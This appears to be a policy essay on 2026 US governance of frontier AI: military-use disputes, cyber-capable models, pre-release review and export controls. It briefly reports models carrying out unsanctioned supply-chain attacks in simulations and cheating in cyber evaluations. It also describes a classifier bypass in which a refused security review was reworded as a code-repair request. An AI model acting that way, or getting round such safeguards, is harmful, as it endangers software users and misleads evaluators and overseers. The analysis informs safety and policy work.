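On 5 June, while the courts were deciding whether the Pentagon could punish one supplier, the White House issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which applies to all suppliers. The memorandum makes it policy to "accelerate the development and use of AI for national security applications" (quoted in Forrest, 2026, *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released*).

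The memorandum's termination provision matters most to suppliers. According to Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, it directs defence and intelligence agencies to terminate, where lawful, their contracts with firms that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's AI policies, including contracts on which such a firm is only a subcontractor. A lab that sells nothing directly to the government could therefore lose the business of a contractor that has built its model into a product for the Pentagon.

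This measure is more restrained than the February orders. It ends contracts without an accusation of sabotage, does not affect private business, and, through the words "where lawful", preserves whatever rights a supplier already has. It is also the kind of less intrusive measure that Judge Lin could not find in Hegseth's reasoning three months earlier. Suppliers worry that "pattern of conduct" is vague. Refusing a clause once is not a pattern, but a company might reasonably wonder whether refusing it in three negotiations would be.

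Tillipman, who writes on government procurement, describes how such preferences can become requirements without legislation. An agency can start by giving bidders credit for accepting a term. Bidders that want to win accept it, and once most have, the agency can make it a condition of bidding. Main contractors then pass the condition to their suppliers, because a false certification could make them liable for fraud against the government. Hegseth required the lawful-use clause from the start, but it can spread through subcontracts in the same way.

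She also points out that every other frontier developer watched what happened to Anthropic. The government is the largest buyer, writes the rules for its own purchases and decides who may compete, so a lab that wants its business has strong reasons to agree early.

### Should a supplier set limits on military use?

The government's argument starts with accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a secretary, but Dario Amodei does not hold elected office. After the April ruling, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority belonged to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, adds a practical argument that a vendor able to withhold a critical technology, alter it or attach conditions to it creates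 an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage.

This argument is persuasive about anything a supplier might do during an operation. Michael claimed that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its exclusions. No commander could plan around that. But Amodei held that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operations beyond its usage policy. Anthropic could not enforce even that policy technically, so soldiers were in no danger of finding Claude switched off.

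The argument is less persuasive about limits that both sides can read before they sign. Many suppliers say what their products are unfit for. Anthropic excluded autonomous weapons largely on these grounds, claiming that Claude would make mistakes and that mistakes with weapons kill people. The Pentagon tests each model itself, so it could check this claim, and Anthropic would have less reason to insist on the exclusion as its models became more reliable.

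Surveillance is different because Anthropic argued that the law has fallen behind the technology, as well as warning that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended. Whether the law has fallen behind is a political judgement, and an elected legislature has a much better claim to make it than a company does. However, the lawful-use clause came from a memorandum by Hegseth, and it would let the executive do whatever Congress had not yet forbidden. An exclusion in one company's contract leaves Congress free to permit or prohibit the practice, and the Pentagon free to buy from a company that doesn't object.

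In their work on AI-enabled coups, Davidson and colleagues warned that governments might stop needing people who can refuse orders. A supplier's right to refuse preserves a little of the check those people provide, though only a weak one if every competitor agrees to sell. Davidson and colleagues were also as worried about the leaders of AI companies as about politicians, which is a reason to prefer public limits, fixed before the sale, to powers a company could use at its discretion afterwards.

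Supporters of the two sides also disagree about which rule makes the country safer. Seventeen former national security officials told the D.C. Circuit in October that no company can promise safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes "invites a supply-chain risk designation". They also feared losing access to the best models and cited the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos, Anthropic's model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Foretek (2026) reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a brief on the other side used Anthropic's own warnings about frontier AI against it. If the technology is as dangerous as the company says, the government has more reason to want full control over what it buys.

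### Declining to buy and punishing a refusal

Nobody in the litigation disputed that the Pentagon may choose another supplier. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move off Claude. One can accept all of the government's argument about military authority and still think that losing the contract was the proper consequence of refusing its terms.

Each further measure can fairly be judged by whether it protects the military as a buyer. Keeping Claude out of a subcontractor's work on a weapons system arguably does, because the subcontractor's product might otherwise bring back the limits the Pentagon had rejected. Lin answered that ordinary procurement rules already deal with risky subcontractors, and that Michael never mentioned the problem in his memorandum. Telling the Federal Housing Finance Agency to drop Claude does nothing for the military, and neither does forbidding a contractor to use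 it in unrelated commercial work.

These wider measures also threatened to cost Anthropic far more than the lost contract, which was worth at most $200 million. Anthropic estimated that they could eliminate between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with doubts about being associated with it. These figures are the company's own, and the injunction prevented most of the damage, but a threat of that size can change how other labs negotiate.

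The designation that survived is close to a refusal to buy. It excludes Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain and does not affect Anthropic's other business, but it extends to subcontractors and carries a label written with saboteurs in mind. Its effect on other companies may come mostly from the majority's reasoning. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that agencies could now use the 2018 statute against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government says it needs. Every frontier lab trains its models to refuse some requests. If such training can count as a supply chain risk without any bad intent, the Pentagon's power as a customer extends to how a lab builds its models, as well as to the terms on which it sells them.

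## Cyber capability and government review before release, April to August 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public. The model could find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks on them with little human help. The next day, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of the company. Eight weeks after the announcement, President Trump, who had revoked Biden's AI order, signed his own, which invited developers to let the government test such models before almost anyone else had access to them.

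### A model its maker held back

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. Anthropic did not train the model to hack. When a user gives it a program and a short instruction, the model reads the code, guesses where it might fail, tests the guesses, and returns a report with a working exploit, which is an input or piece of code that takes advantage of a flaw. A skilled researcher might need weeks to do the same.

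Anthropic offered access only for defensive work, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Eleven other American organisations joined at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 that Anthropic didn't name. The company promised up to $100 million in usage credits. For eight weeks, a private company decided who could use a very powerful tool for breaking into computers. Its terms already barred firms controlled from China or Russia, countries that an export control officer would probably have excluded too.

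Financial officials were alarmed almost immediately. Jerome Powell, chair of the Federal Reserve, warned the heads of the largest American banks about the model, and the governor of the Bank of England said it might "crack the whole cyber risk world open". But Anthropic clearly benefited if people believed its model was extraordinary, so the results from outside testers mattered a lot.

### The 32-step attack

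Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models independently of their developers, published its first results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The evaluation began with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. However, each exercise tests one skill in isolation, and a real attacker has to combine many skills.

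AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. To do this, it must scout the machines, exploit flaws, steal passwords, move between computers and reverse-engineer compiled programs. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the attack's 32 steps into nine milestones, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them. A simple agent program lets the model reason, run a command, read the result and continue, using a standard kit of hacking tools. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens.

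AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview soon afterwards and reported the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had meanwhile become the second model to finish the attack. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that it succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, while AISI's later post reported 3 of 10.

| Model | Complete attacks in 10 attempts | Average steps out of 32 |
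|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5, later figure | 3 | Not stated |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 | Not stated |

With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the table can't establish how far ahead Mythos Preview was. It does show that models from two companies could finish an attack that no earlier model had finished. The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed AISI's other range, a simulated industrial control system called Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. The first version had got stuck in the part of that range made up of ordinary office computers.

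Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that Glasswing partners received a stronger version of Mythos than the one used in some early comparisons, which was an internal checkpoint, a snapshot from earlier in the model's development. Officials who test a model before release can test only the snapshot they get, which may be weaker than the model customers later use.

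AISI's simulated ranges were also easier to attack than a defended network, because they had no active defenders or defensive software and the model paid no penalty for setting off alarms. Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of attempts. On the range, an attacker who tries five times has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7⁵). On a defended network, the first failure may alert someone, who then fixes the weakness. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but could not say whether the model would beat good defences. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which used different ranges, similarly concluded in June that frontier systems could do a meaningful part of a realistic attack but were "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers".

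Other AISI work suggests that the scores could be too low or too high. Before the Mythos Preview tests, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that earlier models got further the more tokens they used, with no plateau, so an attacker who can pay for more tokens would probably do better than the table suggests. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which makes any single success rate harder to interpret.

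AISI first tested how well models could carry out cyberattacks when told to, and by the autumn it was also reporting what they did without such instructions. In simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that other people install, more often than the company's earlier models. AISI also spent part of October investigating an incident in which Mythos 5, a successor to the preview, pursued such an attack. A benchmark of cyber skill would miss this problem because it measures only how well a model hacks on request.

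### What defenders gained

The best evidence on the defensive side is Mosk's study of publicly disclosed software flaws, published in November. He compared the large technology firms in Glasswing with Chinese firms, which had their own AI tools but not Mythos. Relative to the Chinese firms, the firms with access more than doubled their disclosures, an increase of about 36 a month each. They disclosed two and a half times as many high-impact flaws, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

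Publishing so many flaws could help attackers, who also read the announcements, but Mosk finds no sign that they exploited the additional ones. The share of the firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms, from a base of 1.4%. Some of that fall simply reflects the larger number of flaws disclosed, since the number exploited did not change in his comparison with large non-Chinese firms. The result is good evidence that the extra disclosures did no harm, but weaker evidence that attacks became rarer. Mosk also notes that he can see when a company published a fix but not whether its customers installed it.

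How much of this required Mythos is unclear. Epoch AI separates finding a flaw from building an exploit for it. It combined about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend in building exploits, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. It was less sure about finding flaws. The partners had up to $100 million of free usage, and a burst of spending on older models might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of open-source software that other AI scanners had already checked, got one low-severity flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* reports from the government's own trials that many frontier and near-frontier models scan code about equally well if people organise the work properly. AISI's own engineers, using a range of models for two weeks,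 found a fault in the institute's cloud system that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

These findings show that restricting access can achieve only a limited amount. If older models can find most flaws, withholding the newest one mainly withholds the ability to write exploits, which attackers need more than defenders do. That favours a restricted release. But the restriction on Mythos also excluded independent researchers who do useful work finding flaws for bounties. Those who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch. They moved to other companies' software, which presumably helped those companies.

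A restriction also only helps until somebody else has an equivalent model. In the summer AISI found that leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A restricted release is meant to give defenders that time to find and fix vulnerabilities, so they have less of it if officials test the model first.

### From 90 days to 30

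Officials had been considering review before release since at least the spring. They briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a planned order, and an early, unsigned draft would have made review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. By May the draft asked for 90 days of access to each model. Trump called off the signing, saying he didn't want the federal government to slow down innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The version he signed on 2 June was voluntary and asked for up to 30 days.

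The shorter period had a security rationale as well as a commercial one. If a foreign open-weight model arrives four months after the American model it matches, and the review does not slow foreign developers, a 90-day government review uses up three of those four months before any hospital or bank can start patching, while a 30-day review uses up one. But AISI needed a second look at Mythos Preview to see how strong it was, and thirty days is little time to test a model thoroughly, correct mistakes in the tests and retest it.

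### The order, section by section

Section 1 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), states its purpose and presents it as a continuation of Trump's policy of removing burdens on AI companies. Section 2 contains most of the instructions with a 30-day deadline, and they concern the government's own computers. The Pentagon and the civilian agencies had to prioritize defending their networks. CISA was to help state authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, "including, where appropriate, covered frontier models". The Treasury was to set up the clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws, so that teams don't scan the same code, and decides which patches matter most. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it.

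Section 3 has the review. It directs the agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold above which a model is "covered". The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others. The agencies then had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

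- ask whether a model still under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, with protection for its trade secrets;
- choose those trusted partners together with the government.

Until then, developers had picked their own early users, as Anthropic did for Glasswing. The order has no provision for cases where a developer and the officials disagree about a partner.

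The 30 days come before the release to partners, not the public release. The order sets no limit on how long partners can have exclusive access to the model, and it doesn't provide for any decision when the review ends. It gives officials no power to stop the release, even if they find something alarming on day 29, and a review that raises no concerns doesn't entitle the developer to anything.

The clause disclaiming any licensing requirement, at the end of section 3, is narrower than it first appears. It applies only to what is "in this section" and leaves alone whatever powers agencies have from other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. The Commerce Department could therefore use its export powers against Anthropic's models ten days after the signing without contradicting the text. (Section 4 tells the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into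 computers.)

The review covers only cyber capability. Biden's definition of a dangerous model included help with biological weapons and the ability to escape human control. Trump's definition would not cover a model that was very good at either but mediocre at hacking. The Congressional Research Service describes this as part of a shift in federal policy from AI safety to AI security.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

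The agencies had until 1 August to produce the framework, but the government was already using something like it in June. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview, saying the government had requested this. The preview was for a small group of trusted partners whose participation OpenAI had "shared with the government". Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company had planned an open one. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for general release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* collects these statements.

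The restriction lasted only about twelve days, but at the time OpenAI had no framework to join and no published test to pass, and the government had no stated deadline for answering.

The agencies met their August deadline. CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* that an official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but did not describe its contents. Accounts differ on how much the companies knew. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cited people familiar with the plans who said that these companies and Meta had yet to see the details before a briefing on 4 August. Both could be true if the final version differed from the draft. Semafor added that firms without an invitation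 would have to decide whether to opt in to a framework they hadn't read.

By September OpenAI had submitted Astra for review, and Altman called the process "productive". CBS News noted that neither the companies nor the administration has to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. In October Conner was still asking whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, outsiders could lose results like AISI's, which provide much of the public evidence about Mythos Preview.

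### Planning around a secret threshold

Under Biden's order, a developer could calculate before training whether a run would exceed 10^26 operations. Under Trump's order, a developer can't tell whether its model is covered even after training it. It can run public cyber tests, but it doesn't know which tasks the NSA uses, what score would make a model covered, or how many tokens the model gets to work with. The token budget alone could put the same model above or below the threshold. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task when it compares models over time and up to 100 million on its cyber ranges, and recent models do much better with the larger budget.

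The only way to find out is to ask, as hightechir, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, points out. A made-up example shows how strong that incentive is. Suppose that asking takes 3 days, and that a review takes 30 days if the model turns out to be covered. A developer that launches without asking avoids both delays, but if the model is covered, there is a 50% chance that the government steps in, at a cost to the developer equal to 100 days of delay. Call the probability that the model is covered *p*. Then

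expected cost of asking = 3 + 30*p*

expected cost of not asking = 0.5 × 100*p* = 50*p*

Asking is the better choice whenever *p* is above 3/20, or 15%. A developer that thinks its model is probably not covered, but puts the chance at one in five, will still ask the government. If the threshold were published, the same developer would check it and launch. Keeping the threshold secret therefore brings in many models that fall below it. Security officials may well see that as an advantage because they learn about more upcoming models, though they also have more to test.

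The uncertainty affects decisions the company makes months earlier. It can't promise customers a launch date, and it has to pay for computing capacity that may sit idle during a review. It can't easily avoid review by training the model to be worse at hacking if that skill comes from general coding ability, which many customers want. The threshold may also change. In February AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, or increasing almost sixfold in a year. At that pace a fixed threshold would soon cover fairly ordinary models, so the NSA would presumably have to raise it, and a developer planning next year's model would have to guess by how much.

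### Is it licensing?

Conner set out the charge most fully for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. He argued that the administration decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, and that these powers together amount to a licensing system Congress never authorised. ARI's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* also concluded that the June interventions had created a de facto licensing scheme. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute worried that the choice of partners could be used against companies in conflict with the administration.

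The administration's defenders can point to the disclaimer in section 3 and to what the companies said and did. Some prominent executives praised the order as a balance between safety and innovation, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*. Anthropic had voluntarily restricted Mythos Preview, so there was a precedent for asking OpenAI to begin with a small group of partners. Conner himself accepts that the executive branch may sometimes need to act against a dangerous model, and that its action on Mythos may have been legitimate.

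The companies' praise is weak evidence, though. A firm that needs the government's goodwill for its next launch has good reason to praise the process, and a firm that attends the briefings may not mind a hurdle that smaller competitors can't see. It would be more useful to know what happens to a company that declines, but there is no direct evidence on that because nobody has to disclose who took part. The indirect evidence supports Conner. OpenAI changed its launch plans two weeks after seeing the Commerce Department force Anthropic's newest models off the market. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, but Altman's "bad news" makes it clear that the delay was not the company's own idea.

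The order alone doesn't create a licence, because it gives officials no power to refuse. Combined with the export powers, it comes very close to one, and in some respects the combination is worse for a developer than a real licence. An applicant for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria, expect an answer by some date and challenge a refusal in court. The Ninth Circuit panel objected to the lack of such protections in the encryption rules of the 1990s. Their absence also leaves room for favouritism that nobody could detect. Conner's example is an administration that makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee.

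There is good reason to keep the test questions secret. A developer that knew them could train its model to pass, or to fail just enough to avoid being covered, and a foreign intelligence service would learn what the NSA considers dangerous. Whether to keep the threshold secret is harder to decide. Companies would have a reason to stop just short of a published number, as they could with 10^26, but a secret one can be badly wrong without anybody outside noticing. Public benchmarks often contain mistakes. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the tasks in one widely used cyber benchmark were too vaguely described to count. Another benchmark's creators estimated that 30 to 40% of its security flaws could not be exploited in the way the test required.

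None of this justifies withholding the framework, which explains how to ask for a review and how a company's secrets are protected. By Constantin's account, it isn't classified. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes keeping the detailed tests classified but publishing a rough screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. AISI already publishes models' scores and a general description of its simulated networks. Publishing both the framework and a screen would at least let a small developer that wasn't invited on 4 August find out whom to contact.

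## The export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

The executive order of 2 June gave officials no power to keep a model off the market, but ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to do so. It told Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreigner, and the company switched both off for everyone. According to *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's* (Nolan, 2026), the US government had never before used export controls to stop a commercial AI model already in wide public use. The department lifted the controls less than three weeks later, with their legality still unsettled.

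### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, so the public sale of Fable 5 depended heavily on its safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like harmful hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too. This created what the company calls a safety margin, in which someone who got slightly past the classifiers would usually reach something harmless.

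Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. On Thursday 11 June, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to give information about cyberattacks that it should have withheld. It seems not to be publicly known whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative, but a source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

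Several calls between Dario Amodei and senior officials followed, and the two sides disagree about most of what happened. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, wrote that officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company got 90 minutes to pull the model and had not heard about a security threat before then. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an official complains that the company said Amodei was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat or a refusal, and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Several of Fox Business' sources said officials had also told the company plainly that Fable 5 would be their first trial of the June executive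 order, which was supposed to be voluntary.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. He required a licence before any export or transfer of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reasons.

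Blocking internet addresses outside the United States would not have stopped foreign citizens inside the country from using the models. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers that evening and left its older models available. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed controls to establish their users' nationality.

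### How serious was the bypass?

Outsiders know Amazon's report mainly through Anthropic and Katie Moussouris, a security expert who has held two government advisory roles. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic asked her to review the report, and she told The Atlantic that the company wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). By her account, the researchers gave Fable 5 deliberately insecure code. The model refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it, and the researchers then did some more work by hand. Moussouris called this "the model working as intended" for defenders. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that nobody could meaningfully fix this behaviour and trying to would only make the model worse for defence.

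Anthropic's own description of the demonstration changed slightly. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on 12 June, said the demonstration found a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. On 30 June, the company added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. By then, Anthropic had run the same tasks on other models and found that several weaker ones identified the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same code.

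Administration officials described a much more serious problem. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks wrote that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a jailbreak that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the stronger model, Mythos 5. If so, anyone who knew the method could have used those abilities through the public product. Semafor's sources said the government also suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish what evidence there was. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company.

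The published evidence favours Anthropic's account. On 14 June, security experts led by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, asked the government to lift the order. Their open letter, reported by SC Media, called models of the Mythos class "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Stamos said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask for every security bug. He said Amazon wasn't claiming otherwise. Only the Mythos models could turn such findings into fully autonomous attacks. However, Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report, so the other signatories were probably judging it second-hand. She had also received it from Anthropic, whose product was at stake.

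The government had a better argument than the one about cyber weapons. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if American researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release, foreign adversaries could too. On this view, the vulnerabilities in the report hardly matter, because a simple change of wording got past a barrier between the public and one of the most capable hacking models in existence, and the next person to try might get further.

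Anthropic replied that the researchers had bypassed the classifiers only in the safety margin, where they block work that is probably harmless. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. The company also said that no developer can currently prevent every narrow bypass, and that recalling models over a single one would end new releases across the industry. Reddie makes much the same point about any system of control that assumes perfect safeguards.

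An administration official told Axios that other models on the market posed less risk because they were less capable than Mythos. This would justify treating Anthropic differently if the bypass had reached abilities that only Mythos has. But no one has shown that Fable 5 did anything in Amazon's demonstration that competing models could not do.

The bypass also doesn't explain why Lutnick restricted Mythos 5, which was already limited to vetted partners. Concern about the partners themselves may explain it. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) says officials thought some partners' links to China were too close, and that this reportedly referred to a South Korean telecommunications company.

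Some people suspected that a grudge against Anthropic lay behind the order. Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. Sacks denied any connection with the earlier dispute. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about security. The quick settlement is some evidence against a plan to destroy Anthropic, but it doesn't show that a company on better terms with the White House would have received the same letter.

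### Partial relief and withdrawal

Anthropic's engineers met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and the talks continued daily. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that the company no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees, or to the organisations listed in an annex to his letter and their foreign employees. The annex listed more than 100 American companies and government agencies. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 stayed off the market, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

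Supplying the American staff of an American firm in the United States had never required an export licence. But nearly all large employers have some foreign staff, so in practice the annex became a list of approved customers. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day to its own short list of partners, though it was under no export order.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. He wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks making sure Fable 5 had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Users around the world got Fable 5 back on 1 July, a day after the end of the 18-day period Rasser counted. At first, Mythos 5 returned only to a set of American organisations.

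The technical change was small. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the blocked request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company admits that the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. This is partly what Moussouris had predicted. Anthropic could stop the behaviour, but defenders and ordinary programmers lost some useful help. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department's own testers thought well of the old safeguards, even though their failure had prompted the department's order.

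### What Anthropic promised

Along with the new classifier, Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

- It will give officials early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Its own staff will work alongside the testers.
- It will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let them test the fixes, and show them its reports on threats before publication. It will also join the Treasury's vulnerability clearinghouse.
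- It will set up teams to work on the government's research priorities and provide computing power for official tests.
- It will work with the government and its competitors on a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the industry.

Some of Anthropic's commitments continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation. But the commitments go further than the executive order, which doesn't mention staff or computing power. Anthropic did not promise to withhold a model if officials objected to it, and its list of commitments doesn't include a deadline for officials or a standard that a model must meet to pass. The company asked for permanent rules, written into law and applied equally to every frontier developer.

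The commitments are hard to call entirely voluntary. When Lutnick mentioned Anthropic's promise to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" in his letter of 26 June, the company's main new product was still off the market. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove points out that investors would have to consider the risk that the government could switch off the company's models at will.

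Anthropic also proposed a common way to grade jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. In a later post, it described a draft scale from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. The grade depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that takes an attacker no further than existing tools gets the lowest grade, whatever its other scores.

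By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would get that lowest grade because other models could already do everything it unlocked. The bypass's simplicity would otherwise count heavily against it, but here it would not affect the grade. That is sensible for estimating the immediate damage from one technique, but it gives little weight to the officials' worry that an easy bypass may indicate weak safeguards. Evaluators can raise a grade if they think the formula underestimates the risk, but they cannot lower it. Anthropic wrote the scale, and its most important test matches the defence the company had been making for three weeks, so the judgement of the other companies and the government will matter a good deal.

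### The legal basis for the letter

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" notice, a tool the department had already used to block sales of advanced chips to China. Such a notice can require a licence for a particular export, but it can't turn something that isn't an export into one. Lutnick therefore needed a legal ground for requiring a licence, and using a hosted model had to count as an export.

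According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Lutnick cited 15 C.F.R. 744.22, which covers military-intelligence uses and users from a defined group of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Yet his order applied to all foreigners, including civilians in allied countries such as Norway, and he didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. The department could argue that hostile users hide their location, as the fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's distillation complaint suggest. That might justify a broad precaution, but Lutnick didn't make that argument.

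He also cited 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security. Four members of the House, two from each party, questioned this in a letter of 18 June, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed a neighbouring provision, 4817(b)(2)(B), which requires consultation between agencies and public notice before a technology goes on the list. Interim controls presumably exist for cases too urgent to wait, but if the department can impose one by letter and lift it before starting the normal process, the requirement for public notice has little effect.

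Whether access to a hosted model is an export depends on four parts of the regulations. An ordinary export means sending or taking an item out of the United States. A deemed export, under section 734.13(b), requires a "release" to a foreign person inside the country. A foreign person is someone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident.

The legal meaning of "release" is narrower than the everyday one. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in a 2016 rule that seeing an item briefly isn't necessarily a release. Potential access isn't a release either, because it doesn't reveal the underlying technology. The bureau has usually taken the term to mean the transfer of something that embodies the technology, such as source code. It classified cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

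The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Giving a foreigner in the United States a controlled program's object code is therefore not a deemed export.

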